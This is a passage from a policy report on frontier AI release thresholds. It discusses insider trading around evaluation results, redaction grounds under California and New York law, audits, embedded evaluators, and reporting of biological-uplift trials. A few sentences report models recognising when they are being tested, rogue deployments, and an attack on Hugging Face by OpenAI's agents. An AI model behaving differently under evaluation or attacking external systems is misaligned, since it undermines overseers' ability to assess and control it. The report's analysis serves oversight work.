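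Hiding the trigger would also cause problems, because traders need to know when they might be unable to sell, and a surprise halt could frighten them or make them suspect that someone else knew it was coming. Moving the whole index by 7% would be very expensive, so manipulation is less of a worry than with a single bank's shares. A better trigger might reduce the rush without secrecy. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* finds that a halt based on volatility instead of price weakens the magnet effect.

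### Why central banks are vague about rescues

Central banks are often deliberately vague about which failing banks they would rescue and on what terms, a policy known as constructive ambiguity. If a central bank promised to save every bank above a certain size, those banks could take more risks, and their lenders would have less reason to watch them. Smaller banks might also merge just to reach that size.

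When a threshold is vague, people still guess at it, and they can guess wrong. In March 2008 the Federal Reserve helped rescue the investment bank Bear Stearns, and some investors expected similar help for Lehman Brothers. Lehman failed that September without a rescue, which made the financial panic much worse. A clear rule about rescues might have corrected the investors' expectation but encouraged other mistakes.

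This secrecy is mainly meant to stop banks from relying on help, so it has little to do with insider trading. It works only if the banks don't know the rule. That makes it a poor model for a developer's release criterion, which the developer already knows.

Regulators can publish a threshold when people need it to plan and can't easily manipulate the measure to cross it. They have a better case for keeping it vague when the people they are trying to influence don't know the rule and would take more risks if they did.

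### What carries over to AI

Only the developer or evaluator running a virology test could change the score, so an outside trader couldn't manipulate it the way a bondholder might manipulate a share price. Suppose an evaluator has bet against a release and the model scores 78%, just below the cut-off of 80%. The evaluator could raise the score above the cut-off by allowing ten attempts per question instead of one. But the evaluator would usually know the cut-off even if it weren't published, so fixing the number of attempts in advance would protect the developer more than hiding the cut-off.

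Some possible criteria would be easier for outsiders to manipulate. For example, a developer might promise to withdraw a model if people report 20 confirmed ways around its filters in one month. If the public count reached 17, a trader who had bet against the developer's shares could pay people to find three more. The reports would still be true and might make the model safer, but the trader could hold them back and submit them together in the month when they would hurt the share price most.

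In this case, publishing the trigger would help the manipulator. The developer could fix this by judging how serious each weakness is instead of counting weaknesses. Banks addressed a similar problem by choosing a measure that traders couldn't easily move.

A public cut-off could also make a false rumour more convincing. If everyone knows that the cut-off is 80%, they will understand what a forged leak of an 84% score means. But a forger could just claim that the model had failed, which would work even if the cut-off were secret.

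A rush to sell is more plausible than manipulation. If a company's last three models scored 60%, 70% and 78%, investors might sell because they expect the next one to pass the 80% threshold and be delayed. But selling shares doesn't raise the next model's score, so this lacks the feedback that causes the magnet effect. The investors are just using public information to estimate the company's value.

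A rush to download a model could do more harm. Suppose a developer has released a model with open weights and announces that it scored within two points of the cut-off for ending downloads on a new test. People who want a dangerous model would have a good reason to download it that day, and the developer couldn't take the copies back. The developer should suspend downloads before it announces the result, but it can publish the cut-off long in advance.

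### What a listed AI company must tell investors

The risk of insider trading has grown because investors can now buy shares in a company whose main business is frontier AI. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, the document a company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it first sells shares to the public. The full filing became public on 26 October, and trading began on 19 November. The shares opened at $111.50, 34% above the offer price, and the company's value reached $2 trillion, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

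OpenAI plans to wait until 2027 to go public, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Other developers were already part of listed companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June 2026. But a delayed model matters less to investors in a company with large advertising or cloud businesses than to investors in Anthropic, which gets "substantially all" of its revenue from AI.

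Anthropic's IPO filing gives investors good reason to care about release decisions. More than 80% of the company's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, Yeni Şafak reports. The company describes a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as inherent to staying at the frontier (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). A delay of a few months could therefore cost it a lot of revenue.

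In the filing, Anthropic also warns that it regularly has to judge whether a model is safe enough to release but can't guarantee that it will correctly identify the capabilities it should restrict, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Some capabilities may appear only after release and force the company to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense", as quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. Wang and Soni add that models may recognise when the company is testing them, which limits how well it can assess their safety. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also warns it may become less able to measure whether its models behave as intended.

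These warnings are general, and an investor can't learn from them which result would delay a particular model. Anthropic also warns that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains", but investors can't easily tell how much delay it would accept. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the filing understates the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, a long delay may surprise investors more than it should.

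American securities law requires companies to disclose certain things in their share offerings, in regular reports and after particular events, and forbids them to mislead investors. It doesn't require them to announce every important fact as soon as they learn it. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. To decide whether a possible future event is material, courts weigh how likely it is and how large it would be.

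Suppose that halfway through testing, Anthropic thought a model had a 30% chance of failing a release criterion, and that failure would cost it $2 billion in sales. The expected loss would be

0.30 × $2 billion = $600 million

That is about 3.5% of third-quarter revenue, which The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts at $16.96 billion. No fixed percentage makes a fact material, and investors might care more about what the failure meant for later models. A developer would be wise to treat a result like this as inside information even if it isn't sure the result qualifies.

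The SEC also has a rule against selective disclosure, called Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure"). If a listed company deliberately gives material information to investment professionals, or to shareholders who are likely to trade on it, the company must tell the public at the same time. If it does so by accident, it must tell the public promptly. The rule makes an exception for people who have agreed to keep the information confidential.

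Regulation FD therefore doesn't stop a developer from sharing a failed test result with a regulator, or with an evaluator under a confidentiality agreement. A developer needs to be more careful with business partners. Amazon and Google each hold more than $100 billion of Anthropic's shares at the offer price, and both sell its models. If Anthropic told them early about a delay so that they could plan for it, it would need their clear agreement to keep the information confidential, and they could not trade on it.

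### Bets on release dates

People can profit from a release decision without trading shares. Prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi let them trade contracts that pay out if a particular event happens, such as the release of a model by a certain date.

In December 2025 a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by 13 December. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, and four of the accounts together made more than $13,000, according to Drew's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that the traders had inside information.

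The evidence of a problem is stronger at OpenAI. In February 2026, news broke that the company had fired an employee for using confidential information in connection with prediction markets. OpenAI didn't name the employee or describe the trades. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* also covers an analysis by Unusual Whales, a financial data company, which flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as suspected insider trades on OpenAI events since March 2023. Some of them depended on the release dates of GPT-5 and OpenAI's video model, Sora. Unusual Whales looked at signs such as each account's age and the amount it had bet, so it may have flagged some people who were just lucky.

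None of these cases involves a known failure to meet a safety criterion. They concern release dates, which insiders could bet on without any published threshold. The amounts are also tiny compared with what people could make from shares. At a value of $2 trillion, a 1% fall in Anthropic's share price reduces its market value by $20 billion.

### Who gains from knowing first

An invented bet shows whether the harm comes from a public criterion or from early knowledge of the result. A contract pays $1 if a model ships this month, and it trades at $0.60. An employee learns that the model has failed a release criterion and puts the chance of release at 5%, since the developer might still fix the problem or waive the criterion in time. The employee sells the contract for $0.60 and expects to pay out $0.05 on average, so the expected gain is

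$0.60 − (0.05 × $1) = $0.55

On 10,000 contracts that would be $5,500, if the employee could sell them all without moving the price.

Now suppose the cut-off is 80% and the model scored 84%. Outsiders think the model has a 75% chance of shipping this month if it passes and a 5% chance if it fails. A price of $0.60 implies that they put the chance of failure at about 21%.

If the developer had published the cut-off but not the score, outsiders might still pay $0.60. If it had published the score but not the cut-off, they would have to guess whether 84% was a failure. With even odds of failure, the contract would be worth

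(0.5 × $0.75) + (0.5 × $0.05) = $0.40

| What outsiders know | Price of the contract | Employee's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the cut-off nor the score | $0.60 | $0.55 |
| The cut-off only | About $0.60 | About $0.55 |
| The score only | $0.40 | $0.35 |
| Both | $0.05 | None |

An employee who trades on an evaluation result profits by knowing it before anyone else. Publishing the cut-off doesn't create this advantage. Keeping the cut-off secret preserves part of the advantage even after the score is public, because only insiders know whether the model passed.

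A public cut-off could increase the employee's gain in a particular case. If the developer's previous model had scored only 50%, outsiders might think failure was very unlikely and pay $0.70 for the contract, and the employee would gain $0.65. Over many releases, however, outsiders with better information should make smaller mistakes on average, so insiders would have less to gain.

Insider bets can inform the public, but a developer could share the same information directly, without anyone losing money to an insider. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* reports that prediction markets have courted people with inside information because their bets provide a "signal". If the employee sold enough contracts, the price would fall towards $0.05 and everyone would learn that a release was unlikely. Letting staff bet on a delay also gives them a reason to cause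 one.

### Reducing the advantage

The most direct way to remove insiders' advantage is to tell everyone at once. A developer could announce each release decision at a fixed time when stock markets are closed, much as governments schedule the publication of economic statistics. The announcements would have to include decisions to delay, because SB 53 doesn't require a public report on a model that fails and stays inside the company, and insiders could otherwise keep their advantage for months.

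Announcing every disappointing test would be impractical, because developers run many evaluations during training and an early failure may be weak evidence about the final model. A better trigger would be a formal decision to delay or restrict a model whose release date the developer has already announced, since investors and customers may be relying on that date.

Simultaneous publication can't stop people from trading before the announcement, so developers also need trading bans. OpenAI forbids employees to use its confidential information for personal gain, including on prediction markets. Anthropic's rules need to cover everyone who sees its unredacted risk reports. The Tech Portal and Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, reported that most existing shareholders have to wait up to 180 days after the listing to sell, and the co-founders and largest holders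 up to 365 days, but that other employees could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day.

A permanent ban on selling would be hard on employees who receive much of their pay in shares. Companies can instead let them sell only in certain periods, or on a schedule they set while they have no inside information. A ban on betting on the company's own releases burdens employees very little, so it can be permanent.

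Outside evaluators need the same rules. When METR's staff investigated companies' internal models, for example, they could have learned things that would affect several share prices. A trading ban for evaluators should cover every developer they test, as well as close competitors and major suppliers. If one company delays its model, a rival's shares might rise.

Bans are difficult to enforce on markets where traders don't have to give their names. Anyone can trace trades on Polymarket, but only to account addresses. Exchanges that know who their customers are can enforce bans more easily. Pollard (2026) reported that Kalshi found a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast had traded about $4,000 on markets related to MrBeast's videos with "near-perfect" success, and that the editor's employer fired him. Since Kalshi caught trading on this small a scale, it could presumably look for similar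 patterns around AI releases. Developers could help by telling exchanges which of their staff and evaluators had early access.

Delayed disclosure usually makes insider trading worse. If a developer waits 30 days instead of two to announce a failure, insiders have more time to trade and more people are likely to find out. A delay can still be justified when the details would help attackers, for example if a test revealed a way around the filters of a model already in use. The developer could then announce on the first day that it has postponed the new model, and publish the details of the test once it has fixed the weakness.

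## What may be withheld, from whom, and on what conditions

Developers have good reasons not to publish many of the sensitive details in a release decision, but few reasons to withhold them from everyone outside the company. For example, a working method for getting past a model's filters is an obvious thing to withhold from the public, at least until the developer has fixed the weakness, but an outside evaluator needs that method to check the fix.

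California and New York let developers redact published documents on five grounds. Neither state's law requires developers to give the state the unredacted text. Outside checks on redactions therefore depend mostly on audits and on what developers volunteer.

### Five grounds for redaction

According to AGORA's copy of the act, SB 53 allows redactions that are "necessary" to protect the developer's trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or the national security of the United States, or to comply with federal or state law. The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act has the same list of grounds. Each ground covers only some details of a release decision.

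| Ground | A detail it could protect | A detail it would not protect |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | An elicitation technique that took months to develop | A score of 84% against a cut-off of 80% |
| The developer's cybersecurity | The location of the model weights and the list of people who can reach them | Whether the developer thinks its security is good enough |
| Public safety | The laboratory steps on which a model gave the most useful help | The fact that the model gave useful help |
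| National security | Nuclear weapons questions that a government wrote from classified material | The existence of a nuclear threshold |
| Legal duty | Health details of people who took part in a trial, if privacy law protects them | A finding that an evaluator promised by contract to keep confidential |

The last row follows from the wording of the statute. A contract isn't a federal or state law, so a developer can't create a ground for redaction by signing a confidentiality agreement. To redact the finding, it would have to show another ground, such as that the finding also contained a trade secret.

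The wording limits other grounds too. The cybersecurity ground covers only the developer's own systems, so if a model found a flaw in a hospital's software, the developer would need to rely on the public safety ground to withhold details of the flaw. The national security ground mentions only the United States, so a developer that withheld something at the British government's request would have to find another ground.

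Trade secrecy is the easiest reason for withholding information to apply too broadly. California's Civil Code broadly defines a trade secret as information that is valuable because others don't know it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A rival could save months of work by using another company's secret elicitation technique, but it could use that company's bad test score for little except advertising.

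The EU Code and the Seoul commitments use the phrase "sensitive commercial information", which might cover facts that aren't trade secrets. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) gives cost structures and release dates as examples of information that competition policy sometimes treats as sensitive.

Belfield also shows how a disclosure can be split between the public and government. A company could say publicly that its security is sufficient to meet its commitments, and tell its home government which of RAND's five security levels it operates at and what protections it uses. He doubts that some secrets are worth keeping. For example, hiding the location of a very large data centre may do little good when anyone can see its gas turbines in satellite images.

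### What a developer still owes after a redaction

A developer that redacts a document under SB 53 must describe the "character and justification" of the redaction in the published version, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. It must also keep the removed text for five years. The RAISE Act repeats both duties.

Suppose a developer removes two paragraphs from a report on a virology test. It could write "redacted for safety reasons", or it could write this invented note:

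*Two paragraphs removed. They name the three laboratory steps on which the model helped novices most. Ground: public safety. The overall result above includes these steps.*

The longer redaction note explains what kind of information is missing, why, and whether it affects the conclusion, and it gives an attacker almost nothing useful. The shorter one arguably fails to describe the character of the redaction. No known ruling specifies how much detail is enough.

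Redaction also doesn't excuse a misleading statement. SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. If a model scored 84% on one biology test and 40% on three others, a developer might have a valid ground for redacting some details of the first test, but it still couldn't write that its biology tests raised no concerns.

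These rules have a large gap because they apply only when a developer redacts something. A developer that never puts the cut-off in its framework hasn't redacted it, so it doesn't have to explain the omission or keep a record of the cut-off. Since SB 53 probably doesn't require the cut-off, a developer can avoid having to justify secrecy by writing a vaguer framework.

Five years may also be too short. The statute doesn't specify when the period starts, but it presumably runs from the redaction. If a developer redacted a document in 2027 and kept the model in use until 2034, it could destroy the removed text in 2032, two years before it retired the model. Illinois has a better rule for audit reports, requiring the developer to keep the unredacted report for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus five years, or until 2039 in this example.

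The original version of New York's RAISE Act would have let the Attorney General see a developer's unredacted safety protocol, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final version drops this stronger check and follows California's approach instead. The Attorney General might still obtain the unredacted text during an investigation or lawsuit, but would first need some reason to suspect a problem that might be visible only in that text.

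In the EU, the regulator gets the full framework. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and other authorities to request only what they strictly need and to protect the trade secrets and other confidential information they obtain. The public gets a summary at most. Unlike a redacted document, which shows where text is missing, a summary doesn't let readers tell whether the developer removed something or only shortened it.

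### Three real cases of withholding

OpenAI's March 2023 documents on GPT-4 contain a good redaction and a much weaker case of withholding. In the system card, OpenAI printed an early version's answer to a request for instructions on making a dangerous chemical from kitchen ingredients, but replaced the ingredients and handling instructions with short labels in brackets. Public safety justifies this redaction. Readers could see that the model had complied and roughly how detailed its answer was, without being able to follow the instructions.

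In the GPT-4 technical report, OpenAI withheld the model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing both competition and the safety implications of large models. The competitive reason is plausible for most of these items, since a rival could use them to copy the model or estimate its cost. Safety is a weak reason for withholding the amount of compute, because knowing it doesn't help someone misuse the finished model. OpenAI gave both reasons for the whole list, so readers couldn't tell which reason applied to which item.

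The compute figure matters more to governments than it did in 2023, because laws now use compute thresholds. Belfield adds that outsiders can compare a developer's planned compute with its training dates, dataset and expected capabilities. If a company predicts only a small improvement from a training run with ten times the compute of its last one, a regulator would have good reason to ask why.

In the third case, OpenAI chose not to publish the test levels behind the risk tiers in its current *Frontier Governance Framework*. None of the five grounds fits these levels well. A number such as 80% wouldn't help anyone make a weapon or break into OpenAI's computers. A trade secret claim is possible but weak, because a competitor couldn't build a better model or test from the number alone. OpenAI can leave the levels out without proving that any ground applies, because the law treats this as an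 omission, not a redaction.

### Who sees what the public doesn't

Several kinds of outsider can see more than the public does, though the amount varies greatly.

| Recipient | What it can see | What it may or must publish |
|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, and reports of serious incidents | A yearly report on incidents, without names and in aggregate |
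| New York's DIGIT office | Similar summaries and incident reports | A yearly report on incidents, plus other information relevant to safety |
| EU AI Office | The full framework, the Model Report and further documents on request | Only what its confidentiality duties allow |
| Auditor under Illinois SB 315 | Everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents | The developer, not the auditor, publishes a summary and a redacted report |
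| Registered auditor under California's AB 1405 | Whatever access the developer gives | No duty to publish the audit report |
| Verification organisation under California's SB 813 | Whatever access the developer gives | A yearly report on its own methods, which may contain redactions |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Depends on their agreement with the company | Depends on their agreement with the company |

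California's Office of Emergency Services receives summaries of developers' assessments, but SB 53 gives it no express right to the full assessments or the unredacted framework. The office must limit access to the summaries to staff who need to know. If a developer wrote that a model used inside the company "remains below our biological threshold", the office couldn't check the claim from that sentence alone and would have to rely on the developer to answer its questions.

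New York's arrangement is slightly stronger. DIGIT must agree to any schedule other than quarterly reports, while in California the developer can choose another reasonable schedule itself. DIGIT can also pass the summaries to other government bodies. SB 53's clause on sharing information within government mentions incident reports and employees' reports but not these summaries.

The EU AI Office can see more than any other public body in the table, but the public can't easily tell what it does with the information. An official might read that a model scored 84% against a cut-off of 80%, accept a poor argument for releasing it, and never have to defend that judgement in public.

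### Audits in Illinois and California

Illinois was the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers, according to DLA Piper (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. A large frontier developer must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to all the material it reasonably needs. In return, the developer can require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises, keep their contents confidential, and take no copies or notes. These restrictions are sensible for test items or details of a filter, but the developer decides whether to ban notes completely, and a complete ban would make it hard to audit a long document.

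The auditor examines whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's requirements, including its duty to follow its own framework. The audit must also assess the developer's internal controls (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audit report must describe the auditor's methods and the kind of information the auditor reviewed. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

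Within 30 days of getting the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer makes the redactions, even though the report is about its own conduct. The state's emergency management agency and Attorney General also get the redacted copy, but the law gives them no right to the rest, so the auditor may be the only outsider who sees the full report.

California's two new audit laws are weaker. Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. It requires the state to set up a process by January 2028 for designating independent verification organisations, which assess AI risks. Senator Jerry McNerney's office calls it a "voluntary flexible framework", and under the bill text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire one of these organisations. The organisations' annual reports cover their own standards, funding and methods, not the models they assess,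 and can be redacted on the same five grounds as developers' disclosures.

A developer might still want an assessment for legal reasons. If someone sues over harm from a model, a court can consider that the developer had an audit under a standard the state identified, although the audit doesn't settle the case.

From 2029, AB 1405 bars unregistered auditors from selling audits of compliance with California's AI laws, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The auditor gives its report to the company it audited and keeps its records for at least ten years, but the law does not require publication.

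One excellent requirement in AB 1405 is that auditors must report the limits of their work, including any important gaps in their access. If a developer refused to show an auditor the elicitation method for a virology test, the auditor would have to record the refusal. That record would be far more useful if the public could see it.

The final version of AB 1405 does not address confidentiality. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, a 2025 version allowed auditors to disclose a client's confidential information only with written permission or in listed cases, such as an official inquiry by a regulator. Without that clause, contracts will probably determine what auditors may disclose. A developer could use its contract to forbid the auditor from telling anyone that the developer broke its own rules. The whistleblower clause wouldn't help much, because it protects employees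 who report misconduct by the auditor, not by the developer.

### Embedded evaluators

An annual auditor sees mostly finished documents, while an embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company, can watch staff make the decision. If a developer ran a virology test six times and reported only the run that scored 78%, an embedded evaluator would be much more likely than an annual auditor to notice.

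In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match this commitment. Both promises are voluntary. It is unclear how much either company will let the evaluators see, or what the evaluators will be able to publish without permission.

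It matters whether an outside evaluator needs the company's approval to publish. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its report before publication. METR has still published unwelcome conclusions from confidential material, such as its 2026 finding about rogue deployments. But readers of a report that needed the company's approval can't know what it would have included without that requirement.

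A better agreement would let the developer remove material only on the five legal grounds and within a fixed time, perhaps 14 days. The evaluator could then publish its conclusions, even those that embarrass the developer, and note anything the developer had removed or refused to show it.

Evaluators may also depend on the developer for money or computing power. METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the website of Senator McNerney's office. METR also used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. This doesn't show that METR's findings were biased, but few evaluators could have paid for that work themselves. A developer that can withdraw the credits has some influence over how far an investigation goes, so it should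 commit to the full amount before work begins.

### A biological threshold, item by item

The invented virology threshold from earlier can show how to divide the information. The test has 500 questions and a cut-off of 80%. The model scored 84%, and the developer released it with stronger safeguards.

| Item | What the public gets | Who gets the rest | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability description | All of it | Nobody else needs more | It doesn't help attackers, and readers need it to understand the promise |
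| Threat scenario | The type of person, weapon and harm | Regulator and specialist evaluator | A detailed scenario could serve as a plan |
| Test name | The name and version | Nobody else needs more | Researchers can look for known faults in the test |
| Cut-off | 80%, with the rule for sampling error | Nobody else needs more | The developer knows it already, so secrecy wouldn't prevent gaming |
| Test items | A few harmless examples | The independent evaluator that wrote them; an auditor can read a sample on site | Publication would spoil the test, and some items may be dangerous |
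| Elicitation method | Number of attempts, tools, and whether the model had refusal training | Regulator and evaluator | Readers need to judge the effort, but exact prompts could help people misuse the model |
| Result | 84%, with its confidence interval | Regulator and evaluator get the scores by topic | The overall score reveals no method, but scores by topic could show where the model is most useful to an attacker |
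| Safeguard details | The types of safeguard and how often they stop test attacks | Evaluator and regulator get the filter rules and known weaknesses | Attackers could use the rules to get round the filters |
| Decision rationale | The reasons, the evidence and the name of the person who decided | Auditor and regulator get any redacted passages | Outsiders can't judge the decision without the reasons |

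A business partner that builds on the model would need less information than the regulator. The partner should know which safeguards it has to keep on and which uses the developer blocks, but it does not need the test items or the scores by topic. A competitor generally needs only the public version, unless the developer has found a weakness that probably affects the competitor's models too.

Under California's SB 53, a developer can give a model to an evaluator without having to publish a transparency report, because the law doesn't count this as deployment if evaluation is the main purpose. The exemption makes it easier to check a model early, when the developer can still change it.

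A developer also has to consider what people could learn by combining pieces of published information. Suppose it published the model's score on each virology topic and the share of attacks that its filters stop on that topic. The model might score 95% on a topic where the filters stop only 70% of attacks. Together, those figures would show an attacker where to start, even though neither explains how to make a weapon. The developer could avoid this by publishing only the overall figures and giving the breakdown to the regulator.

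The elicitation method is the hardest item to divide into public and withheld parts. If the exact prompts are published, someone might use them on the released model. But if the developer tested a version without refusal training, the prompts may be of little use against the public version, and the case for secrecy is weaker.

If the name of a test used for a biological threshold identified a pathogen that few people had thought of as a weapon, the developer could publish a neutral code name and give the real name to the regulator. A general virology test whose name is already public is unlikely to need this precaution.

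### When trade secrecy hides embarrassment

Critics of redaction worry that companies will call merely embarrassing facts trade secrets. Belfield reports a similar suspicion about training data. Companies often say that their datasets are commercially sensitive, and a dataset that rivals don't have can be a real advantage. But others allege that openness could reveal scraped copyrighted material and so provide evidence for lawsuits, which can be true even of a commercially sensitive dataset.

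Outsiders usually can't tell which reason for a redaction matters more, but they can compare the redaction with what the company has published before. If a developer published its virology scores for four models that stayed below the cut-off, then called the score a trade secret when the fifth reached 84%, the claim would be very hard to believe. A false claim would be harder to detect if the company had never published such scores.

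The usual safeguard against unjustified redactions is to have someone check the removed text in private. This is a good safeguard when the reviewer is independent and has full access. The reviewer could ask whether a competitor would gain anything from the passage, and whether the developer could have removed two numbers instead of a whole page. Anthropic's promise to show its full risk reports to at least 200 employees may also discourage misuse, since any of them might object to a false reason for a redaction. However, employees are less free to complain than outsiders, and many own shares in the company.

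Illinois's auditors should be able to check whether redactions are necessary, because they assess compliance with the section of the law that permits only necessary ones. An auditor who found that a developer had redacted a page of merely embarrassing test results as a trade secret could report a violation.

But the developer would then redact the auditor's report. It couldn't lawfully remove criticism just for being embarrassing, but it would decide first what to redact, and the state would see only the redacted copy. Illinois could close this gap by requiring every auditor to publish a short statement that the developer can't edit. For example, the auditor might state that it read all 14 redactions, that 12 fitted the stated grounds, and that none changed the conclusion about biological risk. Readers would then know that two redactions needed a better explanation, and no trade secrets would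 be revealed.

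## Reporting results and the release decision

Auditors and embedded evaluators can ask a developer how it reached a decision, but everyone else has to rely on what the developer publishes. A reader needs eight pieces of information to tell whether the developer applied its threshold. The table gives them for the invented virology test from earlier.

| What the reader needs | Invented entry | What could go wrong without it |
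|---|---|---|
| A cut-off fixed beforehand | 80%, published four months before the test | The developer could choose the cut-off after seeing the score |
| The model version tested | The final version, without refusal training | A weaker early version might have taken the test |
| Elicitation | Web search and ten attempts per question, of which the best counts | Half-hearted testing could hide the model's ability |
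| Sample size | 500 questions | Readers couldn't judge how much chance affected the score |
| Human baseline | Virologists average 55% | Readers couldn't tell whether 84% is remarkable |
| Result | 84% | Readers would have nothing to compare with the cut-off |
| Uncertainty | A 95% interval of 80.5% to 87% | A narrow pass could look like a clear one |
| Decision | Stronger safeguards, with a named officer's reasons | Readers couldn't tell whether the result changed anything |

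The date on which a developer set its cut-off is the hardest item to prove. A system card comes out after the tests, so a developer whose model scored 78% could claim that its cut-off had always been 80%, even if it was 75% before testing. A developer that doesn't want to publish the cut-off in advance could give a dated copy to an auditor before testing starts, then publish it with the result.

The human baseline shows how demanding the cut-off is. If virologists average 55%, a model that scores 78% is below the cut-off even though it does much better than a typical virologist. In that case, the developer should explain why it set the cut-off so high.

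### The STREAM reporting standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a fuller checklist for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It has 28 criteria in six categories: the test's relevance to a real threat, how the testers built and graded it, elicitation, the model's performance, the baseline for comparison, and how the developer interpreted the results. It also includes examples of good reporting. Developers can use the checklist to write their reports, and outsiders can use it to assess them.

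STREAM measures how well a developer reports a test, not whether the model is safe. A developer could meet all 28 criteria while reporting that its model is extremely dangerous. The standard would still be useful, because readers could see the danger for themselves.

McCaslin and colleagues found that existing reports often gave third parties too little information to judge the quality of the tests. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) states that no model report met all the criteria. A follow-up paper, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), compared three reports from the spring of 2025 with STREAM. Developers wrote those reports before the standard existed, so the gaps don't show that anyone ignored it. Some developers share many details privately with government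 AI safety institutes, so a thorough test can still have a thin public report. It is unclear how well the reports of 2026 would meet the standard.

The first version of STREAM covers only chemistry and biology benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. It doesn't cover trials with human participants or the cybersecurity and alignment tests that the most important releases of 2026 depended on.

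### The Claude Opus 4 trial

In May 2025, Anthropic published most of the eight items, including the cut-offs, for a trial with human participants. Groups of eight to ten people without expertise in bioweapons had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring one. One group had only internet access, while the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed.

The internet-only group scored 25% on average, plus or minus 13 points. The group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, also plus or minus 13. Anthropic measured uplift as the ratio of the two scores:

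63 / 25 ≈ 2.5

It reported the exact figure as 2.53. The figure for a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, was 1.70.

Anthropic had estimated that uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that uplift of 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 was under the lower cut-off, but Anthropic decided that the result was too close to it to rule out dangerous help, and released Opus 4 with the stronger ASL-3 protections. It released Sonnet 4 without them.

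The trial couldn't show that the risk was acceptable, because the true uplift could have been above 2.8. If each group had nine people and the 13 points are standard deviations, which measure the spread of individual scores, the 95% interval for the uplift is roughly 1.7 to 3.6. If the 13 points are themselves 95% intervals, the interval for the uplift is wider, at about 1.4 to 4.4.

The upper cut-off, an uplift of 5, had a worse problem because no model could have reached it in this trial, however dangerous the model was. The internet-only group scored 25%, so even a perfect score would have meant an uplift of only 4. Anthropic may have chosen the cut-off before it knew how the internet-only group would do, but once it knew, it should have changed the measure, for example to the difference in percentage points. Outsiders can spot this mistake only because Anthropic published both the cut-off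 and the internet-only group's score.

### Criteria for weapons uplift

In July 2026 Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, proposed a more complete rule for such trials. Their "threshold exceedance criteria" define who counts as a non-expert, which attacks are in scope, and what result counts as material uplift. The criteria cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

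For biology, a non-expert is someone who has completed at least one relevant college-level course but does not have a degree in the field. Attacks are in scope if they are meant to cause at least 100 casualties.

The researchers tested the criteria on what they call "a pre-release frontier model". They recruited 527 usable participants and divided them, within each type of weapon, into three groups of roughly 45:

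- a control group, which wrote an attack plan with ordinary internet search
- a model group, which wrote a plan with the model's help
- a crossover group, which wrote a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model on the second

Comparing the model group's plans with all the plans written without the model shows whether the model helps people write a plan from scratch, and comparing the crossover group's two versions shows whether it helps them improve a plan they already have. Subject experts who didn't know which plans had involved the model scored each one four to six times, on criteria including accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success.

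Uplift counts as material if, on at least one measure, the improvement is statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons and equals at least 10% of the scale. On a scale from 0% to 100%, that means ten percentage points. Both kinds of help must meet both conditions.

The researchers also require three supporting results before they conclude that a model gives uplift overall. Experts must rate at least 10% of the sampled work as expert-level instruction, more than 70% of the plans must involve technical instructions from the model, and the plans' estimated chance of success must exceed a figure based on past attacks.

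| Type of weapon | Material uplift | Rated expert-level | Estimated chance of delivering the weapon | Estimated chance of mass casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
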